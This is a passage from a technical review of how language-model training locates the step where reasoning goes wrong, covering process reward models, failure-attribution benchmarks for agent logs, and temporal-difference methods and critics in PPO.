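Here cₜ is the probability that step t is correct. If a PRM gave the first three steps of the coat problem 0.95, 0.30 and 0.80, the probability of being the first error would be 0.05 for step 1, 0.95 × 0.70 ≈ 0.67 for step 2, and 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.20 ≈ 0.06 for step 3. Because step 2 is probably wrong, step 3's score has little influence on the result, which avoids the problem of labeling later steps.

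Gadetsky and colleagues also showed that a PRM can learn to find first errors without human labels or known answers. They insert a plus sign after each supposedly correct step and a minus sign after the supposed error, and measure the probability a language model assigns to those signs. The PRM learns to choose error positions that make the signs probable across a batch of solutions. On ProcessBench, it was up to 15 percentage points more accurate than the same base model scoring each solution separately.

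In the original 2024 tests, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9 on ProcessBench and GPT-4o scored 61.9. The PRMs scored lower. Math-Shepherd, whose training labels record how often a step leads to a right answer, scored 31.5. A PRM that Zheng, Zhang and colleagues trained on PRM800K's human labels scored 56.5. The gap between the two PRMs is probably due in part to Math-Shepherd having learned to predict whether a step is useful, while ProcessBench tests whether steps are correct. The two PRMs also started from different base models.

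In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) present a more recent PRM, which scored 75.8 in November 2026. This was the highest score among the PRMs they compared, but well below o1-mini's result from two years earlier. Their comparison includes no general-purpose model released in 2025 or 2026, so it doesn't show how well current frontier models do on this test.

Most PRMs judge a step using only the chain up to that point. GPRM also uses the later steps and its own verdicts on the earlier ones. In a separate analysis, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues found that a PRM without the later steps located the error correctly in 49.2% of cases, placed it at the wrong step in 37.6% and missed it in 13.2%. Adding the later steps cut the share of wrong positions to 15.7%. The researchers attribute the drop mainly to exploratory steps that look like mistakes until later reasoning uses them. For a delayed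 error, the later steps may also contain the contradiction that exposes it.

*PRMBench*, a related benchmark, tests whether a PRM can recognize particular kinds of flaw. Fan and colleagues report that it covers about 6,200 cases and 83,000 steps, without human annotation. Its tests fall into three groups: simplicity covers redundant and circular reasoning, soundness covers false or inconsistent steps, and sensitivity includes missing conditions and deceptive statements. A redundant step can be true and harmless, so PRMBench measures more than any of the three definitions of blame. GPRM scored 74.6 on it and o1-mini scored 68.8, so these two models rank differently than on ProcessBench.

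The solutions in ProcessBench are also short, averaging five to nine steps, depending on the subset. A high score is therefore limited evidence that a model could find errors in chains with dozens of steps, like those Yang and colleagues studied.

### Locating failures in the work of agents

Records of agent runs are longer than solutions to math problems, and one agent's mistake may first become visible in another's output. Fan and colleagues had people label 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs by tool-using agents. The best of 20 judge models, a version of Gemini 3 Flash that reasons before answering, labeled 81.6% of steps correctly. Finding where a run first went wrong is harder than recognizing that it did. The same model matched the human annotators on the position of the first error, or on there being none, in only 65.8% of runs.

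Zhang, Yin and colleagues built the *Who&When* benchmark to test the replacement definition. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, each run labeled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. The three expert annotators spent about 84 hours labeling and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them. They worked from the logs and did not rerun the systems with the mistake corrected, so the labels are informed judgments about what a correction would have done.

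The researchers tried three ways of using a language model as the judge. It could read the whole log at once, read step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choose which half of the log contained the mistake. Reading everything at once was best for naming the agent, while reading step by step was usually best for naming the step. On average, the best methods named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. For logs of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy on the exact step was near zero.

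*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models in October 2026. The table shows how often each judge named the exact step.

| Judge | Short logs (about 9 steps) | Long logs (about 29 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, step by step (2025) | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
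| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |

(Zhang, Yin and colleagues reported the first two rows. GPT-4o did not have the correct answer to the task.)

Models have improved greatly since 2025, but even the best miss the decisive step in about half of short logs and most long ones. The differences among the newer models mean little, because their percentages on long logs appear to come from a test set of only 28 logs, where a single log changes the score by 3.6 points.

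### Tracing a failure through its dependencies

Methods with several stages can improve on a single prompt. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first builds a graph of how information moves through a run. Some links come from the format of the log, such as the link between a tool request and its result. A language model adds others wherever a later step uses something from an earlier one. The model then lists suspicious steps and traces where each one got its information and how later steps used it, which produces a *failure propagation graph*. Finally, the model compares the suspicious steps by judging whether each had a correct alternative available and whether that alternative would have prevented the failure.

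In one example from Who&When, the question is how many films appear in both of two top-ten lists. A web-browsing agent retrieves a table of rankings at step 12, an assistant agent compares the lists at step 16, and the system answers five at step 19. The right answer is six. The graph links the steps as 12 → 16 → 19. The table from step 12 is correct and ranks *Demon Slayer* tenth, with *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it, but at step 16 the assistant puts *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten and leaves out *Demon Slayer*. DeFA therefore attributes the error to step 16, as the human annotators did, rather than to step 12, where the information came from, or step 19, where the wrong number appeared.

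DeFA with GLM-5.2 identified the exact step to blame in 52.7% of all Who&When runs. The best of seven other methods reached 43.5% with the same model, and a single prompt containing the whole log reached 17.9%. Removing the propagation links lowered DeFA's accuracy even when the list of candidates stayed the same.

DeFA reached 80.3% and the single prompt 69.7% on text runs from *Who&When Pro*, a newer benchmark. These runs contain deliberately inserted errors, and some runs have more than one acceptable answer. Both features probably make the task easier, as inserted errors did in Mukherjee and colleagues' tests.

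HPFA, by contrast, tests suspected steps by rerunning the chain. Zhu and colleagues sample up to eight attempts at a problem until they have one success and one failure. A language model splits both into small steps and matches the steps that do the same thing. It also builds a *hypergraph*, a graph in which one link can join several premises to a conclusion, to record which earlier steps each step relies on. The method works backward from the correct answer to a point that both attempts share. Its candidates are the steps after that point where the failed attempt departs from the successful one. It repairs each candidate in turn and lets the model finish the chain. If the new answer is right, the method attributes the failure to that step. Otherwise it moves further back and tries again.

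After five rounds, HPFA had repaired 64.6% of failed chains on MATH500, a set of problems from MATH, compared with 30.9% for the strongest earlier method. Removing the hypergraph lowered HPFA's repair rate on MATH500 to 54.9% but raised it on GSM8K from 76.9% to 81.4%. GSM8K chains average about eight steps, so there are few candidate steps to narrow down. The benefit of the hypergraph grew with chain length and reached 18.6 points on a coding task whose attempts averaged 18 steps.

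These figures measure how often a repair succeeds, and a repair can succeed at a step that was not to blame. In the coat problem, a retry from step 1 would work three times in eight even though step 1 is correct. Starting where the two attempts diverge reduces this risk, but agreement with human labels would be a stricter test. HPFA also needs at least one successful attempt, so it can't help with problems the model never solves.

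### Finding an error and correcting it

Models were surprisingly poor at locating their own errors but could correct them when given their location, according to Zhu and colleagues' summary of *LLMs Cannot Find Reasoning Errors, but Can Correct Them Given the Error Location* (Tyen et al., 2024).

VISCO found a similar pattern for questions about images. Wu and colleagues had models revise their answers after reading a critique, and measured the share of wrong answers that became right minus the share of right answers that became wrong. GPT-4o scored 76.2 with critiques written by people and 28.8 with its own. Several smaller models made their answers worse on balance when they followed their own critiques. The human critiques explained the errors as well as locating them, so the gap isn't due to location alone.

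Models can now find some reasoning errors. o1-mini's ProcessBench score had already shown this for short mathematical solutions by other models, and the 2026 results on Who&When are far above chance. Finding the error is still a serious obstacle for small models and in long records. When Zhu and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to identify the faulty step in each of its failed MATH500 solutions and try again, it solved 11.9% of the problems. It solved 19.3% when a model trained on HPFA's labels identified the step instead. That still left four-fifths unsolved, so correction is hard for this model too.

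Some models may hold more information about an error than they give in their answers. Zheng, Wu and colleagues trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to recognize the decisive step in Who&When logs. On short logs, the probe identified the step from Qwen2.5 7B's activations 47.6% of the time, while the model's own answers were right at most 14.3% of the time under three kinds of prompt. On long logs, the figures were 28.6% and 7.1%.

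Unlike the prompted model, the probe learned from labeled logs, so it may have picked up regularities such as where decisive steps usually occur. To test whether the model itself could use the information, the researchers identified parts of the network that attended to the faulty step and strengthened their influence on the answer. This raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy to 30.2% on short logs but only 10.7% on long ones. The method needed labeled logs to choose these parts, but not to judge a new log.

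## How does temporal-difference learning carry a failure back to an earlier step?

The judges in the previous section must read and understand a failed chain. Temporal-difference (TD) learning instead predicts the chance of success at each step and blames the step where that prediction falls. This turns the value-drop definition of the responsible step into a training rule, but the rule can blame the wrong step when the predictions are inaccurate.

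### Learning from the next prediction

*Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) illustrates the idea with a forecaster who each day estimates the chance of rain on Saturday. Suppose the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. The conventional way to learn is to wait until Saturday and compare every forecast with the actual weather. A TD method raises the forecast for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is available. Arthur Samuel's checkers program used a similar method in 1959, adjusting its evaluation of each position based on its evaluation of the next one. Sutton's paper gave the first proof that a TD method converges to correct predictions.

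For a chain of reasoning, the prediction is the value. If Vₜ is again the value after step t, and rₜ is the reward at that step, the TD error is

δₜ = rₜ + Vₜ − Vₜ₋₁

This is the earlier formula for the advantage, with a critic's predictions in place of the true values. Only the last step, T, receives a reward, which is the outcome reward R, and V_T = 0 because no steps follow it. Training uses the TD errors to correct the critic, by moving Vₜ₋₁ towards rₜ + Vₜ, and to determine which steps to make more or less likely.

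If one adds up the TD errors of a whole chain, every value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. These cancel, which leaves

δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_T = R − V₀

This *telescoping sum* holds whether or not the critic is accurate. The total blame for a failure depends only on the starting value and the outcome, and the later predictions determine how that total is divided among the steps.

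### A good critic and a bad one

Suppose a stronger model than the one in the earlier example solves the coat problem six times in ten. Its value is 0.6 at the start and after step 1. After the false premise in step 2, the value is 0.1, because the model occasionally catches the mistake. It stays at 0.1 until step 6, where the model notes the mismatch but submits $195.56 anyway and gets a reward of 0. (The submission counts here as part of step 6.)

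The table compares a critic that knows these values with one that predicts 0.6 until the end.

| Step | Value after the step, accurate critic | TD error | Value after the step, flat critic | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 (false premise) | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 6 (failure surfaces) | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.6 |

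Both sets of errors sum to −0.6. The accurate critic assigns most of the blame to the false premise and a little to step 6, where the model lost its last chance to recover. The flat critic's estimate doesn't change at the premise, so all the blame goes to the step where the failure surfaces.

Some researchers use the TD error without calling it that. According to *TRACE* (2026), a method for assigning credit to each turn of an agent's work, Setlur and others proposed in 2024 to reward each step by how much it raises or lowers the chance that the final answer will be right. If the outcome reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, this change equals the TD error calculated from the true values.

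### Looking more than one step ahead

One-step TD relies entirely on the next prediction. An *n-step return* waits longer. It adds up the actual rewards over n steps and then uses the prediction at that point:

Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + Vₜ₊ₙ₋₁

Subtracting Vₜ₋₁ from this gives the sum of n TD errors, starting with δₜ. The lecture slides *Eligibility Traces* show these returns as a spectrum from one-step TD to Monte Carlo methods, which wait for the actual outcome and use no later predictions.

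The *λ-return* is a weighted average of all the n-step returns. The n-step return gets weight (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹, and the remaining weight goes to the actual outcome. For step 2 of the coat problem with λ = 0.95, the four predictions after steps 2 to 5 together get a weight of about 0.19, and the final reward gets the other 0.81.

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, turned this average into an estimate of the advantage, which PPO now commonly uses. *Generalized advantage estimation* (GAE) subtracts Vₜ₋₁ from the λ-return, and the result simplifies to a weighted sum of the current and later TD errors:

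Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

(The full formula also includes a discount factor γ, which is 1 here.) The formula gives each step the following credit under the two critics above.

| Step | Accurate, λ = 0 | Accurate, λ = 0.95 | Accurate, λ = 1 | Flat, λ = 0 | Flat, λ = 0.95 | Flat, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.55 | −0.60 | 0 | −0.46 | −0.60 |
| 2 | −0.50 | −0.58 | −0.60 | 0 | −0.49 | −0.60 |
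| 3 | 0 | −0.09 | −0.10 | 0 | −0.51 | −0.60 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.09 | −0.10 | 0 | −0.54 | −0.60 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0 | −0.57 | −0.60 |
| 6 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 |

With the flat critic and λ = 0.95, some of the blame reaches step 2, but steps 3 to 5 each get more, although they contain no new mistake. The weight shrinks with distance from the surfacing step, so the longer the delay, the smaller the originating step's share. Over 50 steps, the weight falls to 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.08. At λ = 1 the weight doesn't shrink, and every step gets −0.60. Outcome reward also treats every step alike. For this failed answer, GRPO would give each step −0.6 before dividing by the standard deviation.

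With the accurate critic, raising λ makes the credit worse: in a failed chain, step 1 goes from no blame to −0.55 or −0.60. This error is noise rather than systematic bias. At λ = 1, step 1 gets −0.6 in the 40% of chains that fail and +0.4 in the 60% that succeed, which averages to zero. At λ = 0, it gets zero in every chain, so training needs fewer samples to learn that step 1 is harmless.

Schulman and colleagues describe the choice of λ as a tradeoff between bias and variance. At λ = 1, the training signal is noisy but right on average, even if the critic is wrong. Smaller values reduce the noise and introduce bias only if the critic is inaccurate. They consider bias the more serious problem because it may lead the model to a poor solution even with unlimited samples. For delayed errors, a low λ therefore makes sense only if the critic recognizes a false premise when it appears.

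They also define a *response function*, which measures how much an action changes the expected reward a given number of steps later. In the coat problem, with every chain ending at step 6, the response to step 2 is zero until the final reward four steps later, when it is −0.5. Using the accurate critic's TD errors as rewards instead moves the whole −0.5 to step 2, and the expected TD error at each later step is zero. This change is a form of *reward shaping*, and it doesn't alter which behavior is best.

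### Eligibility traces

GAE looks forward from each step, so it needs the later TD errors before it can assign any credit. *Eligibility traces* do the same job in the other direction. DTU Compute's *Lecture 12* (2025), from a Danish university course, gives the procedure. Each state has a trace, E(s), that goes up by 1 when the learner visits the state and shrinks by a factor of λ at every later step (again with γ = 1). Each new TD error then updates every state with a nonzero trace:

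V(s) ← V(s) + αδE(s)

where α is the learning rate. In the coat problem, the flat critic's first nonzero error comes at step 6. With λ = 0.95, the prefix after step 5 then has a trace of 1, the one after step 4 has 0.95, and the bare problem has 0.77. If α = 0.1, the error of −0.6 lowers the value after step 5 by 0.06 and the value of the bare problem by 0.046. One failure has changed every prediction in the chain.

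At λ = 0, only the latest prefix has a nonzero trace, so the method is one-step TD. Sutton proved that at λ = 1, a linear predictor ends each sequence with the same weight changes as if it had compared every prediction with the final outcome. TD can compute these changes as the sequence unfolds, without storing all the past predictions. When the critic is a neural network, the trace is a fading sum of gradients, which measure how each parameter affected recent predictions.

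### One step back per attempt

One-step TD has no such shortcut, so a low value moves back through the chain slowly. Suppose the critic stores a separate number for every prefix, starts them all at 0.6, and replaces each one with its new target. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the model never recovers from the false premise. The table shows what happens if the model repeats the failed chain word for word.

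| Failed attempts so far | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | After step 4 | After step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the first attempt, the TD error is at step 6. It moves back one step with each repetition, and by the fifth attempt it is at step 2.

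The low value should spread no further back, because the chains branch after step 1 and other continuations succeed. Suppose the model writes 0.9P in 40% of its attempts and fails, and writes 0.88P in the other 60% and succeeds. Once the critic has learned the value of both continuations, the TD error at step 2 is −0.6 for the first and +0.4 for the second. Over many attempts these errors average to zero, so with a small learning rate the value after step 1 stays close to 0.6. If the critic had been trained on only the failed chain, that value would fall and the blame would move back to step 1.

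Sutton noted that a learner could avoid the slow movement by working backward through a finished sequence, so that each prediction moves towards one that has already been updated. The learner then gives up the advantage of learning as the sequence unfolds, but this matters less for language models, which usually finish an answer before they are trained on it.

Sutton also tested TD on a random walk over a row of seven positions. Each walk starts in the middle and moves left or right with equal probability until it reaches one of the ends. The learner uses ten walks to predict the chance of finishing on the right from each of the five inner positions, and Sutton averaged the results over 100 such sets. When the learner repeatedly went over the same ten walks until its predictions settled, λ = 0 (one-step TD) gave the most accurate predictions and λ = 1 (learning from outcomes alone) gave the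 least accurate. With a single pass through the walks, λ = 1 was again the worst, but the best λ was about 0.3, partly because one-step TD moves information back slowly.

This result has limited relevance to reasoning. Every walk moves among the same five positions, so the learner can combine evidence from many walks. Two chains of reasoning, however, soon differ in wording and share no prefixes after that. If the learner stored a separate value for each prefix, one-step TD would update the prefix just before the final answer and never return to it, so the low value would not spread to earlier prefixes.

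One way around this is to return to a prefix and sample several continuations from it, so that the prefix recurs. The other is to use a critic that generalizes, so that a failure after "the bill is 0.9P" also lowers the value of "the two changes make 10% off" in a different chain. The second method depends on how well the critic learns from sparse rewards. *TPPO* (2026), for example, tries to improve this learning without extra labels or samples.

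A game example from Sutton shows both the benefit and the risk of relying on a critic. A player knows from experience that a certain position loses 90% of the time, then reaches it from an unfamiliar position and wins. A method that learns only from outcomes would rate the unfamiliar position as good, while TD would rate it as bad because it led to a bad position. TD's rating is usually right, and the same reasoning applies to a reasoning chain that adopts a false premise but reaches the right answer by luck. TD could be wrong, though, if the bad position always leads to a win when the player reaches it from the unfamiliar one.

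In principle, this exception should not arise in written reasoning, because a prefix contains the whole history, so different routes lead to different prefixes. It can still arise in practice if the critic treats different prefixes alike. A chain that begins "I will check the answer by applying each percentage separately" may have a good chance of recovering from 0.9P. A critic whose estimate depends mainly on the latest step would underestimate that chance and assign too much blame to the premise.

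### Training a process reward model on TD targets

In *TDRM* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025), the network that learns from TD is a PRM. The target for its score at step t is an n-step return,

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿVₜ₊ₙ

where V is the PRM's own score and γ discounts later rewards. The method then limits the target to between 0 and 1. (Vₜ₊ₙ is the score n steps later, one step further ahead than in the earlier formula, because the PRM is scoring the prefix that already includes step t.)

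This method rewards every step, using a dataset that labels each one as correct or incorrect and adjusting for the step's length. Rewards range from 1 to 2 for correct steps and from −10 to 0 for incorrect ones. TD therefore supplements the step labels rather than replacing them.

One test used the scorers to choose the best of many sampled answers to each MATH500 problem. The table shows how often the chosen answer was right when the scorers' base model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B.

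| Scorer | Best of 128 | Best of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | 52.0% | 54.8% |
| PRM trained directly on the labels | 53.4% | 56.2% |
| PRM with one-step TD | 54.2% | 58.4% |
| PRM with two-step TD | 55.4% | 56.2% |
| PRM with three-step TD | 54.2% | 56.8% |

The largest advantage of TD training over the ordinary PRM was 2.2 percentage points, or 11 of the 500 problems. With Llama 3.1 8B as the base model, TD training gained 0.8 points in the larger test and lost 1.2 in the smaller one. The researchers also tried a version with eligibility traces, which are useful because an incorrect step can immediately affect the scores of the steps before it. This version worked best at λ = 0.8.

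They then used the three-step PRM in reinforcement learning. For each answer, the PRM scores the chain just before its last step. The reward is 0.2 times this score plus 0.8 times the usual reward for a correct final answer. GRPO then gives every token of the answer the same advantage, so training assigns credit to whole answers rather than to steps, even though the PRM can score steps.

The PRM's score can still help when every answer in a group fails. Two failed answers with scores of 0.1 and 0.5 get rewards of 0.02 and 0.10, and GRPO can train on that difference. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which magnifies even a small difference. In such groups, the PRM's scores alone determine which answers training reinforces.

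Zhang, Cai and colleagues trained eight models on 2,500 math problems and tested them on five benchmarks. The combined reward gave each model its highest average score. It beat the final-answer reward alone by anywhere from 0.1 points for Qwen2.5 0.5B to 6.5 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B. For Qwen2.5-Math 7B, the average rose from 44.9% to 47.6%, but nearly all of that gain came from four more correct answers on the 30-problem 2024 AIME.

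These results don't show that TD was responsible for the gains, because the experiments never included the natural comparison, which is the ordinary PRM combined with the final-answer reward. When each PRM was the only reward, the one trained with TD did worse than the ordinary one on four of the eight models, including Qwen2.5-Math 7B, where it averaged 27.5%, compared with 45.6% for the ordinary one. The paper also reports that TDRM needs only 2,500 problems to match a baseline trained on about 50,000. But the final-answer reward alone, with the same 2,500 problems, beat that baseline on two of the four models for which the paper reports that baseline.

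### Does smoothing hide the flawed step?

Zhang, Cai and colleagues present smoother scores as an advantage of TD training. The TD error averaged 0.174 in size for their PRM and 0.281 for the ordinary one. But a good scorer's output should change sharply when the model adopts a false premise, and this measure doesn't penalize a scorer for missing that change. In the coat problem, the average is 0.1 for the accurate critic, for the flat critic, and for a critic whose value falls evenly from 0.6 to 0 over the six steps and so assigns each step equal blame.

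TD learning itself requires the TD errors from a given prefix to average zero over the possible continuations. The true values meet this condition even though they fall sharply at step 2, so TD learning doesn't require smooth values. If TDRM blurs the fall, its targets are the more likely cause.

The published formula suggests how this could happen. Suppose the labels mark step 1 of the coat problem as correct and steps 2 and 3 as incorrect. With one-step TD, the target for step 1 includes its own reward of at least 1, so the limit sets the target to exactly 1 and the score still falls sharply at step 2. With three-step TD, the target for step 1 also includes the rewards for steps 2 and 3, each of which can be as low as −10. The target can then drop to 0, which teaches the PRM to lower its score before the false premise appears. The researchers found that their PRM mainly reduced the scores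 that the ordinary PRM rated highest, which is consistent with this effect. They tested the PRM on choosing answers and on training models, but not on localization, so it is unknown how much the effect blurs the location of an error.

### Temporally coherent reward models

Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, applies TD to the reward models that developers use to train chatbots on human preferences. Such a model learns from pairs of responses, of which people preferred one, and its training uses only the score at the last token. Its scores at earlier tokens are close to noise. *Temporally coherent reward modeling* (TCRM) trains every score to predict the final one, by adding two penalties:

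- The *lookahead* penalty is the squared difference between the score at each token and the final score. This is a Monte Carlo target.
- The *smoothness* penalty is the squared difference between the scores at neighboring tokens. This is a one-step TD target.

In both penalties, training adjusts only the earlier score and treats the later one as fixed. This matters for delayed errors because adjusting both would move each score to the midpoint between the previous score and the expected next one, spreading a sharp fall over several tokens. Nikulkov proves that when only the earlier score moves, the best solution is the expected final score given the text so far, which can fall suddenly.

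To test the partial scores, Nikulkov gave reward models the first half of each of two responses and measured how often they preferred the right one. A standard model based on Llama 3.1 8B was right 51.1% of the time, near chance, and the TCRM version was right 84.7% of the time. Accuracy on complete responses was nearly the same for both models (92.6% and 92.5%).

Too much smoothing lowers accuracy, however. With the smoothness penalty alone, accuracy on half-responses rose to 82.1% as the penalty's weight increased to 3. At a weight of 10, accuracy fell to 76.7% on half-responses and to 87.3% on complete responses.

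In two worked examples, the scores fell at the errors. One response listed the Fibonacci numbers but wrote 10 in place of 8, and its score dropped sharply at the 10 before partly recovering. The other response, a five-step algebra solution, went from 2y = 2 to y = 2 in its third step. Its score stayed level for the first two steps and dropped at the third. These are only two examples, but they show that the score can still drop at a flawed step despite a smoothness penalty.

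ProcessBench is a broader test. Nikulkov trained a TCRM on math solutions labeled only by whether the final answer was right, then marked a step as wrong if the model's score fell too far between the end of the previous step and the end of that one. This is close to using TD errors to find the first mistake. The TCRM's average F1 score was 44.9, compared with 43.2 for the best earlier method that used only outcome labels. A much larger PRM trained on step labels scored 78.3.

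The TCRM's score also ranged from 68.9 on GSM8K to 28.3 on Omni-MATH. This may be partly because Omni-MATH solutions contain many errors that barely change the chance of success, which even a perfect value function would often miss.

The scores are also not true expectations. Nikulkov found that high scores for partial responses tended to be followed by even higher final scores, and low scores by even lower ones. The scores therefore change too little in response to what the model has already written. If this also happens at a false premise, the score will fall too little there, and the telescoping sum will assign the rest of the blame to other steps.

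A TCRM can serve as both reward model and critic in PPO. In chatbot training with Llama 3.1 8B, using one frozen TCRM for both cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%, with similar reward scores. But this experiment provides little evidence about whether TD can assign blame to the right step, because it used λ = 1, which makes each token's advantage the final reward minus the value predicted just before that token. With a good critic, the steps after a false premise then get no blame, but the sound steps before it get as much as the premise itself (see the accurate critic's column for λ = 1).

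## Do critics and eligibility traces find the faulty step in long chains?

In the coat problem, the penalty for a failure has to propagate back only four steps. But PPO usually assigns credit to individual tokens, and a long chain has thousands of them. Whether the flawed step is penalized then depends on how far back the final reward propagates for a given λ and, if it doesn't reach that step, on whether the critic's value estimate drops there.

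### How the final reward fades

GAE multiplies its weights by λ for each token of distance, so the final reward counts for less at earlier tokens. The table shows how much of it remains.

| Distance from the final reward | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 tokens | practically 0 | 0.004% | 37% |

The rest of a token's credit comes from the critic's own predictions. At λ = 0.95, a common default, that credit depends mainly on how the prediction changes over roughly the next 20 tokens, or about a sentence. This would be enough if the critic recognized a false premise at once, but PPO usually calculates the critic's training targets with the same λ, so early in a long chain the critic learns almost entirely from its own later predictions.

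### Two repairs to PPO

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 32B with ordinary PPO on competition mathematics. The model's answers soon became much shorter and its accuracy fell. They traced the problem to the critic and proposed two changes, which they call value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO).

The first change concerns the critic's initialization. Developers often initialize the critic from a reward model, which tends to give lower scores to unfinished text, so its predictions rise as an answer gets longer, whether or not the reasoning is good. Each token gets a small positive TD error, and the earliest tokens accumulate the most of these errors. According to Yuan and colleagues, this bias towards early tokens is why the answers became shorter.

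*Value pretraining* corrects this bias. Before reinforcement learning begins, the researchers freeze the model, sample answers from it, and train the critic on the outcomes. The critic's error fell quickly at first and then slowly, and they interpret the slow phase as the critic learning which tokens help. After the same amount of later training, accuracy on AIME problems was 20.6% with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. Accuracy may have dropped at 150 steps because the critic had begun to overfit.

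The second change is to use separate values of λ for the critic and the model. The critic uses λ = 1, so its target at every token is the actual outcome, and the signal doesn't fade at earlier tokens. The model still uses a value below 1, because noise in the advantages harms its training more than noise in the targets harms the critic's.

The paper reports a rise on AIME from 5.6% to 49.0%, but the 5.6% comes from runs with a limit of 8,000 tokens and the 49.0% from a run with a limit of 16,000. The table compares runs at the 8,000-token limit.

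| Training method | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5.6% |
| GRPO | 35.8% |
| VC-PPO without separate λ | 29.4% |
| VC-PPO, λ = 0.9 for the model | 34.3% |
| VC-PPO, λ = 0.95 for the model | 41.3% |
| VC-PPO, λ = 0.99 for the model | 41.9% |
| VC-PPO, λ = 1 for the model | 29.4% |

The run "without separate λ" matches the λ = 1 run on AIME and a science benchmark, so it probably used λ = 1 for both critic and model. In that case, the table shows that the model benefits from a λ below 1, but not how much reward decay harms the critic. Measuring that harm would require a run with a pretrained critic whose λ stayed at 0.95.

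These results are also evidence that a critic can give useful local credit. With λ = 0.95 for the model, the final reward directly affects only about the last hundred tokens of an answer that can be thousands of tokens long. The model still did better than it did with GRPO, so changes in the critic's predictions must have carried some information about which tokens helped.

*VAPO* (2025), from the same company, ByteDance, keeps both repairs and adjusts the model's λ to the length of the answer. The weights 1, λ, λ² and so on add up to about 1/(1 − λ). Setting that sum to a fixed fraction α of the answer's length l gives

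λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

If α were 0.1, λ would be 0.99 for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 0.999 for one of 10,000, so the credit for a token would depend on a similar share of the answer in both cases. At the first token, the final reward would still have a weight of only about e^(−1/α), or 0.00005, regardless of length, so blame for an early premise would still depend on the critic.

VAPO also gives every token equal weight in the training loss, so that long answers count fully. It allows larger increases in the probability of unlikely tokens, adds direct imitation of correct answers, and samples several answers to each problem. With all these changes, Qwen2.5 32B's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 5 to 60.4, about ten points above DAPO, an improved variant of GRPO that has no critic. The advantage may not carry over to smaller models. *TPPO* compares VAPO with a PPO baseline that used λ = 1. VAPO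 averaged 32.0% on seven math benchmarks with Qwen3-4B-Base, against 34.6% for PPO, and the two were nearly equal with Qwen3-8B-Base.

### Why the critic's predictions stay flat

Setting the critic's λ to 1 stops the reward from fading, but it also gives every prefix in an answer the same target. In the failed coat chain, the target is 0 after the false premise and also 0 before it. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, show what this does to the critic's squared error on one answer. If vₜ is the prediction at token t, v̄ is the average prediction and R is the outcome, then

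(1/T) Σ (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (vₜ − v̄)²

The last term is the variance of the predictions within the answer, so the loss penalizes any change in them. In the coat example with an accurate critic, the values before the six steps are 0.6, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the average squared error is 0.127. A critic that predicted their average, 0.267, at every step would have a lower error, 0.071, although its constant predictions would not reveal the false premise.

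*TPPO* shows that the squared error, averaged over all continuations from a prefix, is lowest when the critic predicts the true value, so training with enough data still favors an accurate critic. But to learn that the value falls at "0.9P", the critic must compare many chains with and without that premise, and long chains rarely share wording.

Li and colleagues identify a second cause. Neighboring prefixes differ by one token, so the critic represents them almost identically, and updating its prediction for one also changes its predictions for the others. The researchers call the result *value flattening*. When they compared a critic's predictions with success rates measured by sampling continuations from the same prefixes, the success rates often changed sharply within an answer while the predictions barely changed. As PPO training went on, the critic became better at telling correct answers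 from incorrect ones, but its predictions varied less within each answer. *SPPO* (2026) describes a similar "tail effect" in ten sampled problems, where a critic's values for correct and incorrect answers overlapped until the last few tokens.

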